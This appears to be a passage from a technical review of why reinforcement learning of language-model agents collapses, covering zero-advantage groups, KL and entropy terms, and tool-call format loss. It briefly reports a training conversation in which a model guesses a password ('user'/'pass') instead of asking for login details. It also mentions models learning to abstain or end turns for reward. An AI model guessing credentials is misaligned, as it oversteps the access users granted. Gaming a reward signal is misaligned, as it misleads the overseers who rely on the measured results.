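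A group also has zero advantage when every sample succeeds. With rewards of 1 and 0, a success probability of $p$ and groups of size $G$, the expected share of zero-advantage groups is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses this case and puts the share at 85% at the worst point of training. With groups of two, the expected share is always at least half. With groups of eight, all-failure groups alone exceed half when the success rate falls below about 8%. Dou's pairs of well-formed samples would have tied less often than this formula predicts, because F1 scores take many values, but pairs in which both samples broke the format always tied.

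### Why the violations rose after step 50

If the test figures are a fair guide to the training samples, about a third of the pairs at step 50 contained one violation and one well-formed trajectory. In each, GRPO made the well-formed trajectory more probable and the other less probable. Only about one pair in 22 consisted of two violations and so gave no signal about the format. The violation rate still quadrupled over the next 50 steps, so zero advantage can't have started the decline. Even at step 100, the reward would still have favoured the format in about 17% of the pairs.

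The small groups may also have contributed by penalizing correct formatting. At step 50, about 62% of the pairs would have contained two well-formed trajectories. Whenever their F1 scores differed, even slightly, the correctly placed tags in the worse trajectory received the full advantage of −1. A larger group would assign smaller advantages to near-average trajectories and average out more of this noise. Dou also updated the model on only two trajectories at a time, so a few unlucky pairs could have moved the weights in a bad direction.

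This explanation is plausible but untested. Dou lists the small groups as a limitation and says they may have contributed to the lock-in. Repeating the run with groups of eight, and testing the model every five steps between steps 50 and 100, would show much more about the onset than the existing checkpoints do.

### Measuring how many groups have stopped teaching

The share of zero-advantage groups is easy to log because GRPO already computes the rewards needed. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this share the Advantage Collapse Rate and count a group as collapsed if the standard deviation of its rewards is below $10^{-6}$. They trained six Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in groups of eight, and each model's average rate was between 28% and 45%.

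A rate this high slows training but doesn't necessarily ruin it. With 35% of its groups collapsed, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still improved from 63.0% to 68.9% on MATH-500, although its score on the easier GSM8K problems fell from 76.5% to 68.7%. In Dou's run, however, the rate reached 100%, and every sample received the minimum reward.

Across 245 set-ups, He and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.785 between the average rate of collapsed groups over the first 100 steps and final accuracy. Final accuracy was about 3 points lower for every extra 10 percentage points of collapsed groups. But the set-ups differed in model size and problem difficulty as well as group size. A weak model on hard problems would have many all-wrong groups and a low final score anyway, so the correlation probably overstates the harm collapsed groups themselves cause.

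*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, uses a looser measure, the share of trajectories with advantages between −0.1 and 0.1. This share grew during training, and the groups with the least varied rewards mostly had a mean reward close to 1. The agents had therefore mastered many of their tasks, so this measure has the same ambiguity as the reward spread.

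He and colleagues also propose a way to learn from collapsed groups. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their method adds a few invented rewards of up to 0.1 when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. The real answers then fall below the mean and get negative advantages. This reduced the rate to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

It would probably not have helped Dou's model recover at step 150. He and colleagues prove that the expected update from an all-wrong group follows the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success, and that gradient shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. Lowering the probability of one garbled text mostly makes other garbled texts more probable, because the model produces almost no valid outputs. Filtering out the zero-advantage groups would not have helped at that stage either, since no groups would have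 remained.

### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus after the lock-in

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are separate terms in the loss, so they made up the whole update once the rewards cancelled. Dou, however, describes this final state as an optimization deadlock with no effective learning signal.

In theory, they should have repaired the model. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.10, an entropy weight $c$ of 0.01 and no reward, the best policy under the exact KL divergence is

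$$\pi(v\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)^{\beta/(\beta+c)}$$

This is the original model sampled at a temperature of 1.1, so its output is slightly more random than before. The original model often broke the format, but it wrote coherent text and usually read a document.

Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimate changes the gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) analyses two common estimates. The simpler one is the logarithm of the policy's probability for a token divided by the reference model's. When this is added directly to the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so on average it does not move the policy towards the reference model. The other is the term $D_{i,t}$ in the GRPO objective. It pushes up the probability of each sampled token with a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which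 on average reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. This version penalizes the policy heavily for dropping tokens that are likely under the reference model, but much less for leaking small amounts of probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

The entropy bonus encourages that kind of leak. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, note that Qwen2.5-7B chooses among 152,064 tokens, of which on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. The bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, at every position in the output. In their experiments, a bonus with a weight of 0.05 drove a policy to the uniform distribution, where every token is equally likely.

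A rough calculation suggests that the bonus could have garbled Dou's model even at a weight of 0.01. Suppose the reference model is certain of the next token, and the policy gives that token a probability of $q$ and spreads the rest evenly over $V=152{,}000$ others. If the KL penalty takes the form $D_{i,t}$ and there is no reward, the average update stops changing $q$ when

$$\frac{\beta}{q}=c\,\log\frac{qV}{1-q}$$

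With Dou's weights, $q$ is about 0.76, so nearly one token in four would be random. That is enough to make text unreadable and break almost any tag.

This is an inference that depends on which estimate Dou's software used, and the paper doesn't specify that. The calculation also assumes that each position can be adjusted independently, and it gives the end point but not how quickly training would reach it. The timing is at least consistent with the inference. The model could still write a working tool call at step 100, when most pairs had probably begun to cancel, but its text was garbled by step 150.

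Other runs show that the effect of an entropy bonus depends on the rest of the training setup. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy weight. Entropy fell when the data contained only mathematics and rose excessively when it also contained programming problems. Dou's second run, with the modified reward, had the same entropy weight as the first and did not turn into garbled text. The bonus alone is therefore not enough to garble the output, but it may do so once the reward no longer counteracts it. Repeating the failed run without the bonus would test this.

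The garbled sample text is better evidence of how random the model had become than the logged entropy value of about 4,809. The entropy of a choice among 152,000 tokens can't exceed about 11.9, so the logged value must be a sum over at least 400 tokens. If it covers one output at the full limit of 3,072 tokens, the average is only 1.6 per token.

### When the KL penalty vanishes as well

The KL penalty can also fail because the policy has moved too far away. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose several points for a wrong one, and get 0 for declining to answer. The model declares its choice in its first token, and the probability of answering is $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is an adjustable score. If $v_0$ is the score before training, the gradient of the exact KL divergence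 is

$$\frac{d}{dv}\mathrm{KL}=\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,(v-v_0)$$

The last factor grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, but the first shrinks exponentially as answering becomes rare. Suppose the model starts at $v_0=2$, where it answers 88% of the time. The pull back has a strength of 0.5 at $v=0$, but only about 0.0005 at $v=-10$, where the model answers about once in 22,000 attempts. The reward gradient and the gradient of an entropy bonus contain the same factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, so they shrink along with the pull.

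Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of 80% hard questions and 20% easy ones. During training, they tested the model on 500 other questions that it could answer reliably. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three seeds. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. On a diagnostic batch at the end of training, the reward gradient norm was 0 and the KL gradient norm was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering, and the reward gradient norm was 108.

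The same factor applies to any token whose probability has fallen close to zero, such as the opening answer tag in Dou's run. The estimate used in GRPO avoids the problem only on average. Its weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, becomes huge for a tag that the policy almost never produces, but the update happens only if the policy samples that tag. If the policy samples it once in 100,000 tokens, most batches contain no pull towards it. The tokens that the policy does sample get hardly any pull. For example, a garbled token with a probability of $10^{-5}$ under the policy and $10^{-10}$ under the reference model has a weight of $10^{-5}$.

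The two cases share only the lock-in. In the abstention runs, declining to answer earned more on average than answering everything, so the reward trained the model to abstain. Dou's model ended up with the lowest possible reward, and the abstention study does not explain how it got there.

The abstention study also shows that such a state can end. The one 7-billion-parameter model that Che and colleagues trained stopped answering by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it recovered to a median of 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. The smaller models had not recovered when their training ended at step 8,000.

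The run continued for at most 100 steps after the lock-in, which is too short to establish Dou's claim that the policy cannot recover from the deadlock. Zero valid outputs in 1,000 tests are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and a single valid output would give its group unequal rewards and restart the learning signal. Still, waiting for one is rarely worthwhile when a team can go back to the step-50 checkpoint.

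### A reward for each document read

Dou's remedy, Contextual Information-Gain Policy Optimization (CIGPO), gives every reading turn a reward of its own:

$$r_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_{\le t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $q$ is the question, $e_{<t}$ is the evidence read before turn $t$, and $e_{\le t}$ also includes the document read in that turn. The reward measures how much the new document increases the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer. If the probability rises from 2% to 40%, the reward is log 20, or about 3.0. A misleading document that lowers the probability gets a negative reward.

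The final turn still receives the F1 score or the format penalty. The information gains ranged from −17 to +29, so Dou normalizes them separately from the final rewards to keep the two on comparable scales. The weight on the information gains rises from 0.1 to 0.3 over the run. Two trajectories that both break the format now usually get different rewards for their reading turns, so their advantages no longer cancel completely.

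| Step | GRPO violations | CIGPO violations | GRPO F1 | CIGPO F1 | CIGPO mean reward (F1 and penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.1% | 31.5% | 0.430 | 0.429 | −0.201 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.4% | 0.033 | 0.432 | 0.344 |
| 150 | 100% | 6.6% | 0 | 0.471 | 0.339 |
| 200 | 100% | 12.3% | 0 | 0.518 | 0.272 |

The CIGPO run ended with an F1 score of 0.518, about twice that of the original model, but it isn't clear that the run was stable. Its violation rate nearly tripled between steps 100 and 200, and the mean reward fell even as the answers improved. It would take a longer run to find out whether the violation rate levels off.

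It's also unclear why the remedy worked. Dou credits the extra variation in reward, which matters most when every sample in a group fails. But at step 50, only about one CIGPO pair in ten would have consisted of two violations, and the violation rate then fell. If the new reward caused the difference at all, it must have helped before lock-in was a danger.

The information-gain reward also does not directly favour well-formed outputs. Across the CIGPO checkpoints, trajectories with format violations had an average information gain of 2.97, compared with 2.10 for well-formed trajectories with wrong answers. The reward also depends on the model still being able to read documents, so adding it at step 150, when the model's output was already garbled, would have produced no variation. Dou suggests that future work exclude malformed turns from the reward. That might reduce noise, but excluding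 whole malformed trajectories would also remove the variation in groups where every sample breaks the format.

*What Broke & Why* reports a similar contrast for a search agent with 4 billion parameters. When trained on F1 alone, the agent made more and more unnecessary searches and collapsed. Its developer stopped the run at about step 600. Training did not collapse when the agent was also rewarded for behaviour such as grounding answers in the retrieved text and searching efficiently. The book attributes this to different rewards rarely ceasing to vary at the same time. In its preferred version, the behaviour rewards fall to zero when the F1 score is zero, because the agent had previously learned to earn them while its answers got worse. The book notes that this version provides no signal if almost every answer fails, which is the situation Dou's reward is meant to prevent. Training with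 a simple sum of the rewards did not collapse either, but the results were worse.

Dou acknowledges that the comparison can establish little. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain part or all of the difference. No experiment isolated the effect of the new reward from the effects of its separate normalization and rising weight. In a preliminary run that limited the information gains to ±0.5 and normalized them together with the F1 scores, the variation in the gains almost disappeared and only 2% of the outputs were correct. Preliminary runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unstable with and without the new reward.

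## Tool calls on the Berkeley leaderboard: misplaced control tokens

Dou's model ended up writing garbled text, while a model that Hao and colleagues trained to call tools ended up writing only an opening tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-turn marker. Both are control tokens, the special tokens that mark structure. Hao and colleagues argue that the model could still use tools and had lost only the format for calling them. Their evidence supports this for single calls but is inconclusive for the long conversations that made up the training.

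### One reward for a whole conversation

The Berkeley leaderboard tests whether models call functions correctly and whether they hold back when no call is appropriate (Patil, Mao and colleagues, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). Its multi-turn part has 800 conversations in four groups of 200. In the base group, the model has everything it needs. *Critical-State RL* (2026) explains that two other groups test whether the model can wait. In a missing-function task, the user asks for something one turn before the necessary tool becomes available. In a missing-parameter task, the tool is available but the user supplies a required detail only in the next turn, and the typical mistake is to change something without that detail. In the long-context group, the relevant information appears among a large amount of other material.

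In one training conversation, a user asks for the price of a business-class flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles and then for a booking. The model does both correctly. The user next asks it to post a tweet about the trip but gives no login details. The model should ask for them, but it tries to post anyway and then guesses the username "user" and the password "pass". Once the user provides the real details, it logs in and posts the tweet.

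Hao and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 conversations, 100 from each group except the long-context one, whose conversations were too long for training. Each GRPO run lasted 300 steps, with up to 30 turns per trajectory. The reward was 1 if the simulated systems ended in the right state and the model had made the necessary calls, and 0 otherwise, so a conversation that went wrong at one point received the same reward as one in which nothing worked.

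With such a reward, a weak model has little to learn from. The untrained Qwen2.5 completed 3.5% of the test conversations. At that rate, at least 75% of groups of eight trajectories would contain only failures and so have zero advantage.

### From stray tags to empty calls

Hao and colleagues sorted the model's outputs during training into four states:

| State | What the output contains | Example |
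|---|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | a valid call between matching tags | `{"name": "search", "arguments": {}}` between tool-call tags, then the end-of-turn marker |
| Healthy response | coherent prose with no tool-call tags | "The answer can be derived by first querying the database", then the end-of-turn marker |
| Polluted text | incomplete or misplaced tags | "The result is", then a tool-call tag and the end-of-turn marker |
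| Collapsed | almost no content | a tool-call tag, then the end-of-turn marker |

Early in the Qwen2.5 run, the model kept tool calls and prose separate. Fragments of tool-call syntax then appeared in its replies to the user, and later its outputs were mainly an opening tool-call tag followed by the end-of-turn marker. At the token level, this change can be very small. After the opening tag, nearly all the probability should go to the token that begins the call. If that probability moves to the end-of-turn marker, every call fails, even if the model would have written the rest correctly.

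Hao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes the collapse by amplifying control tokens when nothing in training protects the structure of a call. Their charts show these control-token patterns becoming more frequent. But this describes the collapse more than it explains it, because it leaves open why the amplification begins. To find out, they would have had to change one suspected cause at a time, for example by leaving control tokens out of the update.

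One suggestion in their appendix is that the model ends the conversation early to maximise its reward or avoid penalties. This doesn't fit their reward, which has no penalties and gives nothing for skipping a necessary call.

A gap in the reward may be a better explanation. The reward depends on the calls and the final state, not on the wording of the replies. After making all the calls a turn requires, the model still has to write something to the user. If the training software treats an unreadable call as the end of the turn, a stray tag in that reply may not lower the reward. A successful trajectory would then get the full positive advantage, including on the stray tag, and the habit could spread to turns that need a call. This would explain why the stray tags appeared in replies first, but it is an inference. Counting stray tags in successful trajectories would be an easy way to check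 it.

Once every trajectory fails, the advantages are all zero, as they were in Dou's run, and only the KL penalty can pull the model back. The penalty's weight here was 0.0001, a thousandth of its weight in Dou's run.

### Other training runs on the same benchmark

A larger model can collapse on these conversations too. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 of them. Accuracy rose 10 to 15 points over about the first 60 steps. Around step 70 the gradient norm began to explode, and accuracy fell back towards its starting level.

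Lu and colleagues also compared KL penalty weights during one stage of a longer training programme. With no penalty, entropy soon collapsed and accuracy declined. A weight of 0.001 only delayed this, while a weight of 0.1 prevented it. Hao and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse in their runs. A strong penalty does not always work, since Dou's run collapsed with a weight of 0.10, but that failure was different. Dou's model became more random, whereas the runs of Lu and colleagues collapsed into a narrow set of behaviours, which a pull towards the original model directly opposes.

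The all-or-nothing reward may be another cause. Lu and colleagues replaced it with the share of turns completed correctly. This made little difference on the base conversations, but on the missing-function and missing-parameter ones, the all-or-nothing reward left accuracy close to zero. Their full method starts with a stage that rewards only valid formatting and valid calls, and later adds error messages that explain what went wrong. It raised accuracy from 7.0% to 36.9%, while GRPO with partial credit but without the stages or the better error messages reached 17.4%.

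Still, an all-or-nothing reward doesn't always ruin a training run. *SEAL* (2026) used one to train Qwen2.5-7B and reached 30.75% on the same benchmark. But it chose the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of conversations, so a collapse late in training would not have affected the score. Hao and colleagues scored the final checkpoint, so their score reflects any late collapse.

Qwen3-1.7B doesn't always collapse without supervised fine-tuning. In *EnvFactory* (2026), reinforcement learning alone raised its multi-turn score on the leaderboard from 16.75% to 18.33%. *EnvFactory* used different training environments and a different reward from Hao and colleagues, so the comparison can't identify which part of their set-up caused the collapse.

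The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may matter as well. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B diverged at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and was stable at $5\times10^{-8}$. Hao and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for their GRPO runs, yet suggest that multi-turn training may need larger rates. These findings are compatible because the runs that benefited from a larger rate all included supervised fine-tuning, which may need larger updates than reinforcement learning does.

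### Whether the skill survives

If the collapse affects only the format, the model should still call tools correctly when it has to write the calls differently. Hao and colleagues tested this on tasks from *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) that involve tools absent from the model's training. They ran the tasks once in the training format, with a structured call between tool-call tags, and once in ACEBench's own format, where a call looks like a line of code in square brackets, such as `[book_flight(from_city_name="Shenzhen")]`.

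| Task type | Untrained, brackets | After GRPO, brackets | Untrained, tags | After GRPO, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User refines a request | 38.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| User changes topic | 20.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Single function call | 46.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Multi-turn | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Average | 26.0 | 24.75 | 31.6 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 scored within about a percentage point of its original average, which is good evidence against general damage. A model that had forgotten how to choose a tool or fill in its arguments could not have scored that high. The same model can look badly damaged on one benchmark and normal on another because a prompt that asks for brackets never leads it to write the tool-call tag, where the errors start.

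But the model already had the surviving skill before reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues go further and suggest that the control tokens may be masking a learned capability. If GRPO had taught the model something useful, we would expect its score in brackets to be higher than the untrained model's, but it was not.

The test also can't show whether the model kept any ability to complete long conversations. It scored zero on multi-turn tasks in both formats, but the untrained model scored only 0 and 2.5, so there was almost no room for a drop. Running the collapsed model on the leaderboard's own conversations in bracket format would test this more directly. So would keeping the old format and forcing the model to begin a proper call after each tool-call tag. Either test would need a stronger starting model, since 3.5% is hardly above zero.

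*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) shows more clearly than the ACEBench test that a skill can survive a change in output habits. It describes Evon, a language model for Indian languages. Before reinforcement learning, an Evon model scored between 69.5% and 80% on leaderboard tasks that require two or more calls in one message. Afterwards it scored 0.5% or less, while its score on simple single calls rose from 86.8% to 94.5%. Its calls were valid, but it made only one at a time. Given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of the 96 cases examined. The ACEBench test does not let a model finish a task it has failed in this way. The training environment had always returned a result after each call, so the model had learned to stop and wait for one. Its overall score fell by less than three points, so this was not a collapse.

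### Adding correct examples to training

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of adding supervision. The simplest was supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, either on correct solutions to the leaderboard conversations or on ToolACE, a separate set of tool-use examples.

Two methods combined supervision and reinforcement learning in the same update. The first replaced one of the eight trajectories in each group with a correct solution. In the second, the model generated two of the eight trajectories with a written hint in the prompt, and the training software removed the hint before calculating the update.

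The remaining methods alternated between blocks of GRPO steps and supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the tasks where all the model's attempts had failed. The "process reflection" version added GPT-5-mini's written analyses of what the model had done right and wrong. According to the analysis of the flight conversation, the model should have asked for the login details instead of guessing the password.

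| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT on leaderboard solutions | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| SFT on leaderboard solutions, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| SFT on ToolACE, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with a correct solution in each group | 1.5 | 0 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

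These scores are percentages averaged over the four groups of conversations. The alternating runs scored best for both models. Even for Qwen2.5, GRPO after SFT added only half a point to the SFT score, or about 2 conversations in 400, which is well within chance.

For Qwen3, the best alternating run scored only 3.25 points above SFT alone. With about 400 test conversations, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage is uncertain. The reflections raised Qwen2.5's score by nearly 6 points and lowered Qwen3's by nearly 4. Qwen2.5's best run also used output from GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, and no run trained on the reflections without GRPO. Some of Qwen2.5's gain may therefore come from what it learned from that output, regardless of the training schedule.

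### Why mixing did worse than alternating

Hao and colleagues blame the poor results of mixing on trajectories that the current model would not have produced itself. Such trajectories can shift the model's outputs quickly, and the KL divergence was much higher in the mixed runs than in ordinary GRPO.

The advantages suggest a further problem when all seven of the model's own trajectories fail. In ordinary GRPO, these trajectories would have zero advantage and do no harm. With a correct solution in the group, the mean reward rises to 1/8. The solution gets an advantage of 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38, which also applies to any well-formed calls it contains. For a model that fails most of its tasks, this turns many inactive groups into groups that penalize its own formatting.

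Clipping also limits what the model can learn from the correct solution. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token that the model gives a probability of 0.1% stops being reinforced once its probability reaches 0.12%. SFT has no such limit, and the alternating runs could also use a higher learning rate for SFT than for GRPO.

The idea of adding a correct solution comes from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. They leave the old policy's probability out of the importance ratio for the expert's tokens and do not clip these tokens. They also give more weight to tokens with low probability under the model, because simple mixing made entropy collapse faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues instead used the same ratio for all trajectories to keep their comparison simple, so their result is weak evidence against the original method.

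Alternation has also done better in mathematics. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and inserted an SFT step whenever they had collected enough questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning, an SFT term added to the reinforcement-learning objective, and the method of Yan and colleagues. They restricted SFT to the hardest questions because SFT made the model fail some easier ones it had previously solved.

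### The collapse of Qwen3 after fine-tuning

SFT before GRPO kept Qwen2.5 from collapsing, but Qwen3 still collapsed. It did better than under GRPO alone for a while, then its performance fell to zero. Hao and colleagues trace this to the tags around Qwen3's reasoning. The model normally reasons between think tags before it acts, and turning this off requires an empty pair of tags. During GRPO, they placed an empty pair before every action, but the SFT examples had none, so the model had learned to write tool calls in a different context from the one it faced in GRPO.

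A second mismatch may have contributed to the problem. The training software removed the empty tags before it calculated each update, so the update adjusted the probability of an action in a different context from the one that had produced it. This would also affect Qwen3's plain GRPO run and may partly explain its fall from 12.5% to 1.5%. The runs with hints have the same weakness, because the hint is in the context when the model acts but is missing when the update is calculated.

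If the alternating runs used the same set-up, the mismatches can't be enough to cause a collapse. But the alternating Qwen3 runs had only 200 GRPO steps (in blocks of 50, 50 and 100), compared with 300 for the runs that collapsed, so some of their apparent stability could come from stopping earlier. The alternating Qwen2.5 runs had the full 300 steps, so they are better evidence that alternation helps.

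### Fine-tuned models that know only one format

On ACEBench, SFT produced the opposite failure from GRPO. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 could call unfamiliar tools in the format it had trained on, but it scored zero in brackets:

| Training of Qwen2.5 | ACEBench, tags | ACEBench, brackets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT on leaderboard solutions | 24.1 | 0 |
| SFT on leaderboard solutions, then GRPO | 6.5 | 0 |
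| GRPO with a correct solution in each group | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| GRPO with hints | 0 | 22.5 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The fine-tuned model probably kept writing tool-call tags when the prompt asked for brackets, though Hao and colleagues show no outputs from this test. If so, it had learned to use one format at the expense of following the prompt. The collapsed GRPO model could still use brackets when asked, even though it could no longer write a call in its usual format.

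The run that combined SFT and GRPO is the most worrying in practice. Its training curves were smooth and its leaderboard score was the highest of any run without alternation, but its score on unfamiliar tools in the familiar format fell from 24.1% after SFT to 6.5% after GRPO. A team that tested it only on the leaderboard would have seen a slight improvement. The model trained with a correct solution in each group scored just 1.5% on the leaderboard but 23.2% on the unfamiliar tools, so it could still write valid calls and had not collapsed structurally.

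Larger fine-tuned models have a similar weakness. Watt-Tool-8B is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra training on tool calls. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it scored 75.6% on ordinary tool-use tasks, compared with 46.6% for the original Llama model. But on tasks where the request was faulty and the model had to describe the fault in a prescribed form instead of making a call, Watt-Tool-8B scored 6%, compared with 21% for the Llama model.

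Alternation reduced but did not remove the dependence on one format, since even the run with reflections scored less than half of the untrained model's 26% in the bracket format. Fine-tuning on examples in several call formats might preserve more of the model's ability to follow the prompt, but none of these runs included it.

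## Household tasks in ALFWorld: limits on the size of updates

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even when the model has first been fine-tuned on correct examples. In *ARLArena* (ICML, February 2026), Wang and colleagues, a different team from RAGEN's, started every ALFWorld run from a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters and varied the training method. With two of the methods, CISPO and SAPO, success rose quickly and then collapsed together with the format. Both methods keep lowering the probability of tokens from failed attempts after GRPO would have stopped. The collapse disappeared when they discarded the most outdated failed attempts. This evidence is stronger than in most other cases because they intervened on the suspected cause, but it explains the policy's drift better than the loss of format.

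### Building a stable baseline

In one ALFWorld task, the model must put a cool egg in the microwave. It reasons that an egg is probably in the fridge, then writes "go to fridge 1" between action tags. Each training batch covers 16 tasks, with eight trajectories per task and up to 50 turns per trajectory.

Wang and colleagues added three stabilizing measures to GRPO, one after another:

| Measure | Change in success rate (points) |
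|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on high-scoring trajectories | +20.71 |
| Penalty of 0.1 for format violations | +7.34 |
| KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 | +18.10 |

The format penalty applies to missing tags, badly nested tags and text outside the tags. GRPO scored 62.36% in the final comparison, so if the three gains add up to that score, it would have scored only about 16% without them. But the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added. The model had already learned the format from the fine-tuning examples before training with the penalty began, so the penalty might have raised the score much more without fine-tuning.

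The KL penalty gave a large gain here, whereas removing it delayed collapse in the RAGEN experiments. The choice of reference model may explain the difference. If the reference here was the fine-tuned model, the penalty pulled the policy towards a model that already wrote valid actions.

Wang and colleagues also tuned each method's own settings until the success rate stayed steady over the last fifth of training. That criterion doesn't rule out collapse, since a run that has failed completely also has a steady success rate.

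### How four methods limit an update

Importance ratios move away from 1 because the policy changes while it is still training on one batch. The training software treats each turn as a separate sample, so 128 trajectories of up to 50 turns provide up to 6,400 samples. If the update size of 256 counts turns, the model can go through 25 updates before it generates new text, and the last update uses data from a policy 24 updates old.

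In all four methods, a sampled token contributes $c\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to the update, where $A$ is the advantage and $c$ is a factor that depends on the method. Suppose the clipping limit is 0.2 and a token has an advantage of −1. Earlier updates have halved the token's probability, so its ratio $\rho$ is 0.5.

| Method | Factor $c$ when the advantage is negative | $c$ at a ratio of 0.5 |
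|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\rho$, or 0 if $\rho$ is below 0.8 | 0 |
| CISPO | $\rho$, up to a maximum of 1.2 | 0.50 |
| SAPO | $4\,\sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x))\,\rho$, with $x=1.05\,(\rho-1)$ | 0.47 |
| GSPO | the whole turn's ratio $s$, or 0 if $s$ is below its limit | depends on the turn |

GRPO's objective takes the smaller of −0.5 (unclipped) and −0.8 (clipped). The result, −0.8, is a constant, so its gradient is zero and GRPO stops lowering this token's probability.

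In this example, CISPO keeps the gradient at half strength because it treats the ratio as a fixed weight on $A\log\pi_\theta$. Clipping can change that weight but never removes the token from the update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced the method because ordinary clipping was dropping rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. These words start with low probabilities, so their ratios exceeded the upper limit after a single update. That is a good reason to relax the upper limit for tokens with positive advantages, but it doesn't apply to the lower limit for tokens with negative ones. *MiniMax-M1* used no lower limit, and neither did Wang and colleagues. A lower limit of 0.8 would not have helped here, since it would have raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.8.

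SAPO (Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization) replaces the cut-off with a gradual reduction. In the table, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and 1.05 is the "temperature" for negative advantages, which controls how quickly the reduction sets in. Because a ratio can't fall below zero, $x$ can't fall below −1.05, and the part of the factor that multiplies $\rho$ never drops below 0.77. SAPO therefore puts almost no limit on updates for tokens that are becoming less probable.

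GSPO applies the limit to whole sequences, which in these runs means whole turns. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that because the reward applies to a complete response, the limit should too. They use the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\exp\Big(\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in turn $i$. Averaging brings $s_i$ close to 1, so the limits must be narrow. For ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues set them at 0.003 below 1 and 0.004 above. In a turn of at most 230 tokens, one token with a ratio of 0.5 removes the whole turn from the update if every other token has a ratio of 1. In a longer turn, GSPO lowers that token's probability at nearly full strength.

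Narrowing the limit on update size from about 0.01 to 0.001 raised GSPO's success by 3.36 points, but narrowing it further to 0.0001 lowered success by 9.88 points.

### Quick gains and a collapse near step 130

On ALFWorld, CISPO and SAPO at first improved faster than GRPO and GSPO in both task success and format-following. Around step 130, the gradient norms and KL divergence of CISPO and SAPO exploded, the share of validly formatted actions dropped sharply, and success fell. GSPO improved more gradually and remained stable.

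The success rates show that the problem depended on the task:

| Method | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 8B | Sokoban, 4B | WebShop, 4B | WebShop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.36 | 50.92 | 83.90 | 57.71 | 73.98 |
| GSPO | 78.61 | 79.70 | 82.22 | 72.48 | 83.15 |
| CISPO | 54.42 | 30.83 | 26.02 | 54.71 | 73.74 |
| SAPO | 25.16 | 1.93 | 30.25 | 52.10 | 74.47 |

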